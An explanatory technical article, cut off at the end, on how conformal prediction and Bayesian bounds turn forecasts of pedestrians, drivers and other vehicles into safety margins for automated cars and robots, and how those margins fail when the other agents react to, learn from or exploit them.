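# Safety guarantees that rest on predicting what other adaptive AI systems will do

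## How can a prediction about another agent become a safety guarantee?

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and drones move among people and machines that they do not control. To stay safe, they usually forecast where the others will go and keep some extra distance in case the forecast is wrong. Roboticists call the system whose safety is at stake the *ego agent*. The people and machines around it are the *other agents*. Statisticians and control engineers have methods for choosing the extra distance so that a designer can guarantee, for example, that a car will keep clear of pedestrians on at least 95 percent of its trips. That guarantee depends on assumptions about how the other agents behave, which are harder to defend when those agents respond to the ego agent, learn from it or take advantage of it.

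A car approaches a crossing where a pedestrian stands at the kerb. A predictor, typically a neural network, outputs the path the pedestrian will most likely take over the next few seconds. Pedestrians will not follow that path exactly, but suppose the designers have found a distance r such that pedestrians stay within r metres of it in 90 percent of encounters. The planner can then draw a tube of radius r around the predicted path and look for a route outside it. The tube is the *prediction set*, and r is the *safety margin*. An encounter in which the pedestrian leaves the tube is a *miss*, and the share of encounters without a miss is the *coverage*. The designers choose α (alpha), the share of misses they will tolerate, so the target coverage is 1 − α.

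*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman et al., 2025) uses the same example of a car and a pedestrian. The car must always keep a clearance b from the pedestrian. The margin r, which is the hard part to find, is added to this clearance, so the car's planned position must be at least b + r from the pedestrian's predicted position at every moment. If b is 1 metre and r is 0.8 metres, the car passes no closer than 1.8 metres to the predicted position.

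### From past errors to a margin

Split conformal prediction is a way to find r from past errors, without any model of how pedestrians decide. It belongs to a wider framework that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out in a 2005 book. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give the algorithm in four steps, which for the car look like this:

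1. Divide the recorded encounters into two piles, and train the predictor on one of them.
2. Run the predictor on each of the N encounters in the other pile, the calibration set, and write down how far off it was. This number is the *nonconformity score*. For a whole path it can be the largest gap between the predicted and the actual position.
3. Sort the N scores from smallest to largest and pick the one whose rank is ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
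4. Use that score as the radius r in the next encounter.

With 99 calibration encounters and α = 0.1, the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. If the 90th smallest error was 0.8 metres, r is 0.8 metres.

A counting argument shows why this works. Rank the next encounter's score together with the 99 old ones. If nothing sets the new encounter apart from the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it falls among the 90 smallest with probability 90/100. This happens exactly when the new score does not exceed the 90th smallest of the old 99. The formula has a "+ 1" because the ranking includes the new score. When no two scores tie, coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(N + 1), so it exceeds the target only slightly.

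If the calibration set is too small, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list, and the radius is infinite. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, put the minimum at (1 − α)/α cases, which is 9 for 90 percent coverage and 99 for 99 percent.

The counting argument works for any predictor, good or bad. A bad predictor makes large errors, which widen the tube and may leave the car no way past it, but the coverage still holds. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that the guarantee holds for any score, though the choice of score determines whether the sets are useful.

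The argument needs the condition that nothing sets the new encounter apart, which is formally called *exchangeability*. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if reordering it never changes its joint probability distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The requirement is weaker than that, because draws without replacement from a fixed pool are also exchangeable, though they are not independent. Someone given the 100 scores on shuffled, unmarked cards should have no better than a 1 in 100 chance of picking out the new one.

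### What the 90 percent is an average of

The guarantee is of *marginal coverage*, meaning that it averages over both the new encounter and the draw of the calibration set. Lindemann and colleagues stress that for a robot this means an average over runs, with no promise about any single run. But a manufacturer would normally calibrate once and then drive with the resulting margin for a long time. If encounters are independent, the true coverage of one fixed margin follows a Beta distribution. With 99 cases and α = 0.1, its mean is 90 percent and its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points, so about 46 percent of calibration sets produce a margin that covers less than 90 percent of future encounters. With 1,000 cases, Angelopoulos and Bates note, coverage typically lies between 88 and 92 percent. A designer who has only 99 cases can set the margin using a higher-ranked error, such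 as the 94th smallest, which gives at least 90 percent coverage for about 94 percent of calibration sets. This refinement requires independent encounters, and exchangeability alone is not enough.

A more serious problem is that averaging over encounters can hide consistent failures on one group. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a population in which 90 percent of people belong to group A and 10 percent to group B, with prediction sets that are always right for A and never right for B. Overall coverage is 90 percent, as promised. At the crossing, group B might be children who run. *Conditional coverage* is the stronger property that the target holds within each kind of case. It usually matters more for safety, because the pedestrians who are hardest to predict may well be the ones who end up in front of the car.

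For a few known groups, the remedy is to calibrate each group separately, which requires enough data from each one. If 10 of the 99 encounters involve children, the rank for children is ⌈11 × 0.9⌉ = 10, so their margin is the largest error recorded among them. With only 8 such encounters, the margin would be infinite. For features that vary continuously, such as walking speed or distance from the kerb, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that any method guaranteeing coverage at every value, whatever the distribution of the data, must return intervals of infinite expected length. Their proof relies on the fact that a finite sample almost never contains the exact feature value in question, so behaviour at that value could be wildly different without affecting the data.

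### A planner that stays outside the tube

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) builds these margins into a motion planner. The planner is a model predictive controller. At each time step it computes a sequence of steering and acceleration commands, carries out only the first, and then computes a new sequence from fresh observations. It minimises a quantity such as distance to the goal, while keeping the planned position away from each pedestrian's predicted position by at least the required clearance plus the conformal radius for that time step.

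The safety proof takes one line of geometry. If the car is at least b + r from the predicted position, and the pedestrian is at most r from it, then the car is at least b from the pedestrian. What remains is to make the second condition hold over a whole trip. Lindemann and colleagues split the permitted failure probability evenly over the T time steps, because the chance that at least one step fails cannot exceed the sum of the chances for each step. The split is expensive. In their driving test they allowed 5 percent failures over 30 steps, or about 0.17 percent per step, and with 1,500 calibration trajectories the formula then selects the 1,499th smallest error, the second largest on record. (Scoring each path by its single largest error, as Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues do, avoids the split, at the price of one radius for the whole path.)

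That test took place in CARLA, a driving simulator, at an intersection with four pedestrians. The car violated the clearance constraint in one of 100 runs, while the theorem allows about five violations. The one-step tubes contained the pedestrians 99.985 percent of the time, above the required 99.83 percent. In a separate simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test trajectories stayed inside tubes designed for 95 percent. The margins were, if anything, wider than necessary. However, the driving test departed from the theorem in two ways. For each prediction distance, the team used the smallest of the radii computed at different times, and they let the planner relax the constraint when it could not find a feasible route.

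As long as the car follows a route that satisfies the constraint, it can violate the clearance only if the pedestrian has left the tube, which counts as a miss. A pedestrian who turns round and walks away from the road has also left the tube but is in no danger, so the collision rate can be far below the miss rate. The collision rate can also exceed the miss rate, because when no route satisfies the constraint, the car may hit someone who stayed inside the tube throughout. The theorem therefore requires the planner to find a feasible route at every step.

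Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the pedestrian trajectories used for calibration and the new one are independent draws from the same distribution, and that nothing the car does changes that distribution. They argue that the second assumption is approximately true if the car drives conservatively, but acknowledge that it ignores what happens when a robot comes too close to a pedestrian. Their experiment could not test this assumption because the 100 test runs used pedestrian trajectories from a dataset collected beforehand.

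### Bounds from a probability model

The Bayesian alternative starts from a probability model of the other agent. The designer assigns a prior probability to each type of agent and specifies how likely each type is to produce each behaviour. The designer then uses Bayes' rule to update the prior on observations. A *credible bound* is a set of behaviours that has probability 1 − α under the updated model.

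Suppose the car's model assigns prior probability 0.92 to the pedestrian waiting and 0.08 to the pedestrian crossing. A 90 percent credible set then needs to contain only waiting. Now the pedestrian leans towards the road, which under the model has probability 0.1 for those who wait and 0.8 for those who cross. The updated probability of crossing is 0.064 / (0.064 + 0.092), about 0.41, so the set must include both behaviours. The bound has changed within a second in response to this particular pedestrian's movement. A conformal radius stays fixed after calibration unless the predictor or the score uses such cues.

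Deliu and Liseo (2025), in *The Interplay between Bayesian Inference and Conformal Prediction*, formally distinguish conformal from Bayesian probability. The conformal probability refers to repeated draws of both the past data and the new case, while the Bayesian probability is conditional on the data already seen and holds under the model's own predictive distribution. The Bayesian probability is thus closer to what a passenger wants to know, which is the risk from this pedestrian now. But it is correct only if the model is, and if the model is wrong, the true coverage can be higher or lower than stated.

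The choice between Bayesian and conformal methods depends on how far one trusts the model. *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, reports that as the Bayesian assumptions become less accurate, Bayesian intervals stay narrow and lose coverage, while conformal intervals keep their coverage but widen. Bayesian sets do better when the model is correct. In one such comparison, *Bayesian Optimization with Conformal Prediction Sets* (2022) found that the credible sets were well calibrated everywhere, while the conformal sets were much wider than necessary where data were sparse. A designer can also combine the two methods by using the Bayesian model's predictive density as the conformal score, which restores marginal coverage even if the model is wrong, provided the cases are exchangeable.

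Another response is to adjust the model's confidence according to how well it fits the behavior observed. In *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018) flew a quadcopter around a walking person and had it track, in real time, how well its model of human motion explained what the person was doing. When the fit was poor, the predictions covered a wider area and the quadcopter stayed farther away.

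### Four kinds of other agent

Whether any of these bounds holds in practice depends on what the other agent does with its experience of the ego agent. There are four cases to distinguish.

An *indifferent* agent behaves the same whatever the ego agent does. A pedestrian absorbed in a phone is nearly indifferent to an approaching car. The assumptions of Lindemann and colleagues can hold for such agents, as long as the calibration encounters come from the same streets and conditions as the new ones. A margin calibrated in summer may fail in snow, but the car's own driving doesn't cause that failure.

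A *reactive* agent responds to the ego agent, here the car, according to a fixed rule. For example, a pedestrian might step out whenever an approaching car slows early. Such an agent breaks the assumption that the car's actions don't affect how others behave. The 99 old scores are still exchangeable with one another, but if the car now drives differently from the car in the recordings, the hundredth score comes from a different distribution and the argument about ranks no longer applies to it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of pedestrians who crossed in front of a slow car, whose data are not exchangeable with data from a car that accelerates. Binny and Dixit (2025) point out in *Who Moved My Distribution?* that adding a margin also changes how the car drives. Engineers can still, in principle, calibrate against a reactive agent by holding the car's policy fixed and recording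 new encounters under it. Because the policy and the agent's rule are then both fixed, the encounters come from one distribution and are exchangeable again.

Holding the policy fixed does not help with a *learning* agent, because the agent's response rule changes with experience. Local drivers may discover over some months that the automated car always gives way, and pull out in front of it a little earlier each week. The calibration scores are then not exchangeable even among themselves, because errors tend to grow over time, and the newest score is more likely than the others to rank high. In the extreme case where every error is larger than the one before, the hundredth always exceeds the 90th smallest of the first 99, so coverage is zero. The sorted list of past errors still looks ordinary, because sorting discards their order. Learning can also make drivers easier to predict, which leaves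 the margin wider than necessary.

A safety guarantee based on predicting another agent depends heavily on what counts as one case. If each encounter is one case, a pedestrian who learns during an encounter and never meets the car again still follows a fixed rule, however complicated. The guarantee can fail when learning carries over from one encounter to the next, or when many other agents run the same software and receive the same update.

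A *strategic* agent learns in order to exploit the margin. The score of the next encounter depends on the radius itself, because the agent picks its behaviour after working out where the boundary lies. The counting argument does not account for this, because it treats the new case as one more draw alongside the old ones. A strategic agent can choose behaviour outside the tube whenever that benefits it. Methods that correct the margin after every error do not need exchangeability, but they guarantee coverage only on average over time. A strategic agent also need not cause any misses. If a second vehicle's planner has found that the car always leaves 1.8 metres, that vehicle can take the gap at every junction while staying well inside its predicted tube, so the car may never get to go first even with 100 percent coverage.

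A Bayesian bound requires the model to represent each kind of agent differently. For a reactive agent, the model must include probabilities that depend on the ego agent's actions. For a learning agent, it must describe how those probabilities change with experience. For a strategic agent, the prior must give some weight to an opponent that is itself modelling the ego agent.

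## Why does a safety margin change the behaviour it was calibrated on?

Suppose the designers of the car at the crossing calibrate a radius of 0.8 metres and install it. The car now plans wider routes and brakes earlier than the car that collected the calibration data. In response, some pedestrians step out sooner, and others hesitate because they cannot tell what the car is about to do. The predictor's errors now follow a different distribution from the one for which 0.8 metres was the right radius. If the designers recalibrate on the new encounters, they get a new radius, which changes the driving again.

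This is a *policy-induced shift*, a change in other agents' behaviour caused by a change in the ego agent's policy or margin. Binny and Dixit call it endogenous distribution shift. Cherenson and Panagou (2026) conclude in *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* that, because of this loop, engineers generally cannot calibrate such margins offline, on data collected beforehand.

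Evidence from real roads suggests that drivers treat a cautious automated car differently. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of human drivers cutting in ahead of a Waymo car with 3,172 cases of them cutting in ahead of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres ahead of human drivers. Among cases at similar speeds, the difference was still about 1.7 metres. Gaps under 5 metres were rarer ahead of Waymo cars, though (9.1 percent against 14.4 percent).

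Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that automated cars add at least 2 metres of buffer, because designers typically calibrate safety envelopes on traffic between human drivers. But the extra buffer changes the conditions for cutting in front of the car, and drivers may respond to that too. The data don't show how they would respond, because nobody varied the buffer.

Simulations can vary the ego agent's behaviour. Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, tested a range of predictors with two motion planners in a simulator where the surrounding traffic reacts. In a recorded dataset, the other vehicles cannot react to the car, so a predictor's accuracy there can differ from its accuracy in use. Tran and colleagues found that driving performance had no strong correlation with accuracy on the dataset, but correlated strongly with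 accuracy measured in the simulator while the planner was using the predictor. They concluded that the missing reactions are the dominant cause of the mismatch. *Closing the Loop* (2025) found that predictors lost little accuracy on unfamiliar recordings but notably more when a planner acted on their output in simulation. Those simulations used highly interactive scenes, so rare situations probably explain part of the drop.

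### The loop in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows where repeated recalibration can lead. Suppose that when the car drives with a margin of r metres, it would need a margin of 0.6 + k × r metres for 90 percent coverage. Here k measures how strongly the others react. Each extra metre of margin makes them harder to predict, which raises the margin needed by k metres. Suppose also that prediction errors are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so that we can calculate coverage from the margin.

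The designers start with a car that has no margin, record its encounters, install the margin that those encounters call for, and repeat. With k = 0.5 this happens:

| Margin in use (m) | Margin needed at that setting (m) | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 77% |
| 1.05 | 1.125 | 84% |
| 1.125 | 1.1625 | 87% |

The margins approach 1.2 metres, the only value that equals the margin required once it is installed (0.6 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 1.2). Every margin in this sequence is too small, although each was correct for the data that produced it. If designers start above 1.2 metres, coverage never drops below 90 percent. From 2 metres, for example, the margins shrink to 1.6, 1.4 and then 1.3. A designer who knew k could install 1.2 metres at once.

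A stronger reaction moves the end point further away. At k = 0.9 it is 6 metres, which is wider than many streets allow. At k = 1.1 there is no end point, because 0.6 + 1.1 × r exceeds r for every positive r. The margins grow from 0.6 to 1.26 to 1.99 metres and beyond, and coverage stays below 82 percent however large they get. Real pedestrians' unpredictability would eventually level off, but the planner would run out of feasible routes long before then.

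If k is negative, a wider margin makes the other systems easier to predict. With k = −0.5, the recalibrated margins are 0.6, 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, alternating between too wide and too narrow as they settle towards 0.4.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem of predictions that influence what they predict to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that publishing an authoritative economic forecast changes the economy and so invalidates the forecast. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a published forecast can still come true. Suppose forecasts and outcomes both lie between 0 and 1, and the outcome depends continuously on the forecast. Then the curve of outcomes against forecasts must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome it causes. This argument requires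 the upper limit as well as continuity. The line 0.6 + 1.1 × r is also continuous, but it need not meet the diagonal because margins have no upper limit.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought this reasoning into machine learning. Its main tool is the *distribution map*, which assigns to each predictor θ the distribution D(θ) of the data that results from deploying it. A predictor is *performatively stable* if it is the best predictor for the data it brings about, so retraining on those data returns the same predictor. The 1.2 metres in the example is stable in this sense.

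Stable points do not always exist. Perdomo and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below one half, and 0 otherwise. With each retraining, the prediction then jumps between 0 and 1, forever. To rule out such jumps, they require the distribution map to be *ε-sensitive*, meaning that moving the predictor's parameters by some distance moves the distribution by at most ε times that distance. They measure the change in the distribution by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other.

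Their main theorem also requires the loss, the function that scores the predictor's errors, to curve upwards at a rate of at least γ, and its gradient to change at a rate of at most β. If εβ/γ, which corresponds to k, is below 1, each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by that factor or less. At 0.5, five rounds reduce the distance to at most about 3 percent of the original. If any one of the conditions fails, Perdomo and colleagues can construct cases in which retraining never settles.

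Later work does not need the sensitivity condition. According to *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), Farina and Perdomo showed that one can efficiently compute a stable mixture for any distribution map. A mixture is a collection of predictors from which the designer draws one at random for each deployment. The 2026 paper adds an algorithm that needs exponentially fewer deployments. But a stable mixture is stable with respect to average loss, and a low average loss does not guarantee that a car's safety radius will hold 90 percent of the time.

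Even an ordinary stable point may be a poor place to stop. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the predictor. A different way of driving might make pedestrians far more predictable, but the designers would see no sign of it in their records.

### How much coverage a shift can cost

The *total variation distance* between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. The probability that the pedestrian stays inside the tube can therefore differ between the calibration and deployment distributions by at most this distance. If that probability is at least 1 − α in calibration, it is at least 1 − α minus the distance after deployment. With 90 percent coverage in calibration and a distance of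 0.07, coverage after deployment is at least 83 percent.

The radius depends on which encounters happened to be in the calibration set, but the inequality holds for every possible radius, so it also holds on average over calibration sets. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) prove the bound in this form in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*.

In the example with k = 0.5, errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.67 metres before the first margin, and between 0 and 1 metre afterwards. An error above 0.67 metres is the event whose probability changes most, from zero to one third. The bound therefore guarantees at least 57 percent coverage, and actual coverage is 60 percent.

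The bound is rarely so tight. If pedestrians became much easier to predict, the total variation distance would also be large, even though coverage would rise. Designers also can't estimate the distance until they have deployed the margin and observed the response, unless they assume in advance how strongly the others can react.

### Coverage at the equilibrium

Mahrous and Di Pietro assume that the distribution map is *L-sensitive*, meaning that the total variation distance between D(f) and D(g) is at most L times the distance between the predictors f and g. They chose total variation because it limits the change in the probability of every event, and coverage is the probability of an event. A small Wasserstein distance does not guarantee a small change in coverage, because if most errors lie just inside the radius, a shift of a few centimetres can turn nearly all of them into misses.

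One of their examples is a bank that lends to everyone whose credit score is above a threshold. If receiving a loan changes an applicant's probability of repaying by λ, and the density of applicants at any score is at most B, then L is λ × B, because moving the threshold affects only the applicants whose decision flips. With λ = 0.2 and B = 2, L is 0.4.

Their target is *equilibrium-valid coverage*, meaning coverage of at least 1 − α under the distribution that the stable predictor produces. They argue that this is the distribution that matters, since organisations retrain deployed systems until they settle. Their transfer theorem applies when retraining has produced a predictor within distance d of the stable one. If the designers deploy that predictor, collect fresh data, and calibrate on those data by the split conformal method, coverage is at least 1 − α for the predictor in use, however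 large L is. By the total variation bound, coverage at the equilibrium is then at least 1 − α − L × d. With L = 0.5 and d = 0.1, a 90 percent target guarantees at least 85 percent coverage at the equilibrium.

This framework assumes that people react to the predictor and not to the radius, so designers can freeze the predictor, measure its errors and add the radius last without changing anyone's behaviour. That may be reasonable for a bank that publishes an interval around a forecast. In a car, however, the radius changes the route, which shifts how others on the road behave, so the fresh calibration data describe encounters with the car as it drove before the radius changed. Designers can treat the radius as part of what the car deploys, but then fresh calibration alone no longer guarantees coverage for the new radius.

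### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that if L is 1 or more, no method using finite data can guarantee both equilibrium-valid coverage and a useful prediction set in every L-sensitive environment. To count as useful, the set only has to exclude at least one possible outcome some of the time. The proof uses two environments, which can be restated in terms of traffic.

A car predicts the probability θ that a driver will yield, and drivers respond to the prediction. In one town, the true share who yield is θ plus a tiny amount η, capped at 1 − η. In another, it is θ minus η, but never below η. Both towns have L = 1, because changing θ by 0.1 changes the share by at most 0.1. The only stable prediction is 1 − η in the first town, where nearly everyone yields, and η in the second, where almost nobody does. A useful prediction set with 90 percent coverage at equilibrium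 must therefore be "yields" in the first town and "does not yield" in the second.

The designers therefore have to find out which town they are in. Suppose η is 0.0001 and they record 1,000 encounters with θ set to 0.5. On average, 500.1 drivers yield in one town and 499.9 in the other, but the count varies by about 16 through chance alone. Trying other values of θ does not help enough. Collecting more data does not restore the guarantee either, because Mahrous and Di Pietro reduce η in proportion as the data grow, so for any amount of data there is a pair of towns that the designers cannot tell apart.

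For any fixed pair of towns, the designers could eventually tell the two apart with enough data. The theorem excludes a guarantee that covers all environments at once, but it does not show that each environment with L above 1 is hopeless. The proof for L = 5 uses the same two towns, since a town with sensitivity 1 also satisfies the weaker limit of 5. The obstacle here is that the designers cannot tell which town is theirs, although both have a stable prediction. In the margin example at k = 1.1, by contrast, no stable margin existed.

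### The price in data

Below L = 1, the feedback magnifies small errors. Suppose that when the prediction is θ, the share who yield is a + L × θ in one town and a + δ + L × θ in another. The shares differ by δ for any given prediction, but the towns' stable predictions differ by δ/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, a difference of 0.01 becomes 0.1, because each round of response adds nine tenths of the previous change: 0.01 + 0.009 + 0.0081 and so on.

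With n observations, the smallest detectable difference is roughly 1/√n, so the uncertainty about the equilibrium is of order 1/((1 − L)√n). Keeping that uncertainty fixed requires data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that is 4 times as much data at L = 0.5 as for a population that does not react (L = 0), about 11 times as much at L = 0.7, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9.

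Mahrous and Di Pietro present this as a lower limit for every method that produces useful sets. Their argument about how hard it is to locate the equilibrium is convincing, but their inference from that to lost coverage is weaker. They acknowledge that no useful set reaches the target in one of the two towns. Designers would fall short there even if they knew which town they were in, so their ignorance doesn't explain the lost coverage.

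They also give two methods that achieve coverage close to the target. The first retrains repeatedly, discards the early rounds, averages the predictors from the later ones, and calibrates on fresh data generated under the averaged predictor. It attains the 1/(1 − L)² rate if the loss is well behaved. The second makes weaker assumptions about the loss but needs data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, which is 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9 as at L = 0.

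### What the experiments tested

Most of the experiments are simulations built to match the theory. In the main one, outcomes follow a bell curve with mean 0.3 + L × θ and standard deviation 1, and the target coverage is 90 percent. Mahrous and Di Pietro varied L from 0 to 0.7 and the sample size from 50 to 100,000, with 2,000 repetitions each, and recorded how much data it took to bring coverage within 2 percentage points of the target. The formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97 fits the results well. It gives about 200 observations at L = 0 and 525 at L = 0.5. That is a 2.6-fold increase, smaller than the fourfold increase in 1/(1 − L)², because the constant 97 does not depend on feedback. A separate simulation went up to L = 0.9, and its errors were roughly the predicted size only from about 5,000 observations onwards.

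To test the transfer theorem, predictors were deployed at known distances from the equilibrium. Coverage depended almost entirely on the product of L and the distance, as the theorem suggests, and stayed above the bound for products up to 0.3.

The simulations show a gradual decline around L = 1. As L rises towards 1, coverage stays near 90 percent only because the method returns the full set of outcomes more and more often. In the two-environment construction, with at least 5,000 observations, it returned the full set in over 99.7 percent of runs. For a car, this is better than always returning a narrower set that would sometimes be wrong, because a prediction set containing every outcome leaves no route and the car stops.

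The most realistic test used a public dataset of credit records, with simulated applicants who changed their features to get a better score. As the manipulation grew stronger, the coverage of an ordinary conformal method calibrated on the original records fell well below 90 percent, while the retraining method stayed close to the target with wider intervals. However, the retraining method also had fresh calibration data, and the test didn't include a baseline with fresh data but no repeated retraining, which would have shown how much each contributed.

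### What the number L measures

L depends on how one measures the distance between predictors, so the choice of measure can determine whether L is above or below the threshold of 1. If the total variation distance grows by at most 0.5 per metre of margin, L is 0.5. For the same reaction, L is 0.005 if the margin is measured in centimetres and 500 if it is measured in kilometres. The two-town construction avoids this problem because the prediction and the share of drivers who yield are both probabilities between 0 and 1. The number k also avoids it because it is measured in metres of required margin per metre of margin in use.

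This matters in the bell-curve simulation, where L is the number of units the mean outcome moves when the prediction moves by one, while the total variation distance changes by only about 0.4 × L. If L were 1.5, the sensitivity as the theorem defines it would be about 0.6, which is below 1, yet retraining on the average outcome would diverge because each round would multiply the error by 1.5. Retraining converges only when the whole loop shrinks errors, and this depends on how the predictor responds to the data as well as on how people respond to the predictor. Mahrous and Di Pietro therefore require Lβ/γ to be below 1 for their faster method.

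The conditions for convergence depend on the choice of distance. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) slightly changes the assumption on the distribution map and proves that retraining can converge even for losses that Perdomo and colleagues had to exclude. A sensitivity estimated in one framework therefore cannot simply be used in another framework's theorem.

Mahrous and Di Pietro advise designers to estimate L before full deployment, for example from pilot deployments, and to limit the predictor's influence on decisions if the estimate is 1 or more. But L has to hold for every pair of predictors, and a pilot compares only a few, so it can reveal that L is large but not establish that it is small.

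Cherenson and Panagou instead bound the change in the prediction error directly, as a multiple κ of the change in the margin, so κ is similar to k. For simulated drones that carry a load together, they derived a κ of 0.106 for light drones and 0.324 for heavy ones, and every change they measured stayed within the resulting bounds. They could derive κ because they knew the controllers of all the drones, but nobody has the equivalent equations for pedestrians and other companies' cars.

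### The path and the fixed map

Equilibrium-valid coverage applies to the point where retraining ends. In the margin example, that point is 1.2 metres, but before reaching it the car drives among real people with 60 percent coverage in the first round and 77 percent in the second. A bank can tolerate a few bad rounds of lending, but a car company whose margin takes 20 rounds to settle needs a guarantee for each round.

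The equilibrium also stays fixed only if the distribution map does. Perdomo and colleagues state that deploying the same model at two different times must produce the same distribution, and Mahrous and Di Pietro keep this assumption. The assumption fits reactive agents but not learning agents. Suppose that local drivers grow bolder, so that the 0.6 in the example rises by 0.1 metres between one recalibration and the next, while k stays at 0.5. The equilibrium margin then rises by 0.2 metres each round, and in the long run the recalibrated margin is 0.2 metres too small every time.

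## Can the margin be recalibrated safely as other agents react?

Engineers can respond to a policy-induced shift by recalibrating after every change of margin. But in the margin example, a car that started without a margin had too little coverage in every round until the margin settled. A more careful method widens each new margin to allow for the largest change in behaviour it could cause in the others, so that coverage holds in every round. This method works only if designers know how strongly the others can react and the others' response rule stays fixed.

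### Recalibrating until the margin settles

Binny and Dixit tested plain recalibration on simulated vehicles that start on the edge of a circle and head for points roughly opposite, so their paths cross near the middle. Each vehicle forecasts the others' paths with a neural network and keeps replanning to avoid them. The ego vehicle starts with no margin. In each round, the researchers record 250 encounters, compute a conformal radius for each of ten prediction steps, and move the current radii 80 or 90 percent of the way towards the new ones. They stop once the radii barely change.

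Their convergence proof multiplies two sensitivities. The first is the most that the distribution of encounters can shift per metre of change in the radius, and the second is the most that the calibrated radius can shift per unit of change in that distribution. The product has the same role as k in the margin example. If it is below 1, every round brings the encounters closer to a single stable distribution.

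The limit on the calibrated radius is harder to justify. Binny and Dixit measure shifts by the Wasserstein distance, which averages over all encounters, and argue that under mild assumptions the radius moves no further than the distribution does. This holds when every error changes slightly, but it can fail when a few errors change a lot. Suppose 90 percent of errors are zero and the rest are 1 metre, so the radius for 90 percent coverage is zero. If the error in one encounter in a thousand changes from zero to 1 metre, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.001 metres, but the radius rises from zero to 1 metre.

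Even when the rounds converge, the safety guarantee covers only the stable point. The two-vehicle simulation, in which the designers allowed 15 percent misses, shows what can happen on the way there:

| Round | Runs with a collision | Misses | Runs that reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 42.5% | – | 57.5% |
| 1 | 0% | 0.2% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.5% | 16.6% | 90.5% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 12.25% | 93.5% |
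| 4 | 0.5% | 12.35% | 96.5% |

The first radii were much too wide, and the correction in round 2 made them slightly too narrow. The researchers also tried calibrating once on 1,000 encounters, as many as all the rounds combined. The ego vehicle never collided in this test, but it sometimes got stuck in a standoff, and only 90.5 percent of runs succeeded. Retraining the neural network in each round as well raised the success rate to 97 percent.

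With three vehicles, all using margins and a target of at most 10 percent misses, calibrating once instead made the radii too narrow, and the vehicles left their tubes 40 percent of the time. Recalibration with retraining started worse, with 71 percent misses in the first round, but the rate then fell to 27, 12 and finally 7 percent. Recalibration with retraining had a success rate of 97 percent, against 88.5 percent for calibrating once, a relative gain of 9.6 percent and the largest that Binny and Dixit report. A designer who calibrates once may therefore not even know whether the margin will be too wide or too narrow.

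Recalibration without retraining worked less well with three vehicles. It ended with an 11 percent miss rate and an 87.5 percent success rate. When the researchers continued past the stopping point, the radii began to move again. They concluded that the fixed point was unstable. The swings were larger when each round moved the radii most of the way to their new values.

In the margin example, whether smaller steps help depends on k. If the margin moves only a share γ of the way to its new value, each round multiplies its distance from the fixed point by 1 − γ + γk. At k = −1.5, full steps overshoot by more each time, but half steps give a factor of −0.25, so the margin settles. At k = 1.1, the factor exceeds 1 for every γ, so smaller steps only slow the margin's movement away from the fixed point.

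In the three-vehicle simulation, each vehicle changed its own margins between rounds, so the response rules that each vehicle faced also changed. The researchers could coordinate these changes because they controlled all three vehicles.

### How far the next policy can move the others

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues presented a method at a control conference in June 2026 that starts with a radius wide enough that the designers already know it is safe, then shrinks it as data come in. A policy here is a fixed sequence of commands for one trip, which the car carries out whatever the particular pedestrian does.

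Comparing the same encounter under the old and new commands shows how far a new policy can move a pedestrian. The pedestrian has the same intentions both times, so any difference in their path is a reaction to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues assume that a small change in the car's position or commands changes the pedestrian's next position by at most a proportional amount. Adding up these changes over the trip gives a constant β. At any moment, the pedestrian's position differs between the two encounters by at most β times the largest change in any command.

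The predicted path is the same in both versions, so the prediction error can grow by no more than the pedestrian's actual path shifts between them. If errors stayed below q in 90 percent of encounters under the old policy, they stay below q plus β times the change in commands in at least 90 percent under the new one. This step comes from adversarially robust conformal prediction, a method for data that an attacker may have altered by a limited amount, but here the change comes from the policy update.

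The new radius must therefore be at least q plus this sensitivity term. But the term depends on the new commands, which depend on the new radius, so the designers cannot compute it before choosing a radius. One solution is to try radii from q upwards, have the planner compute its commands for each, and take the smallest radius that is at least q plus the resulting sensitivity term.

### Solving for the next radius

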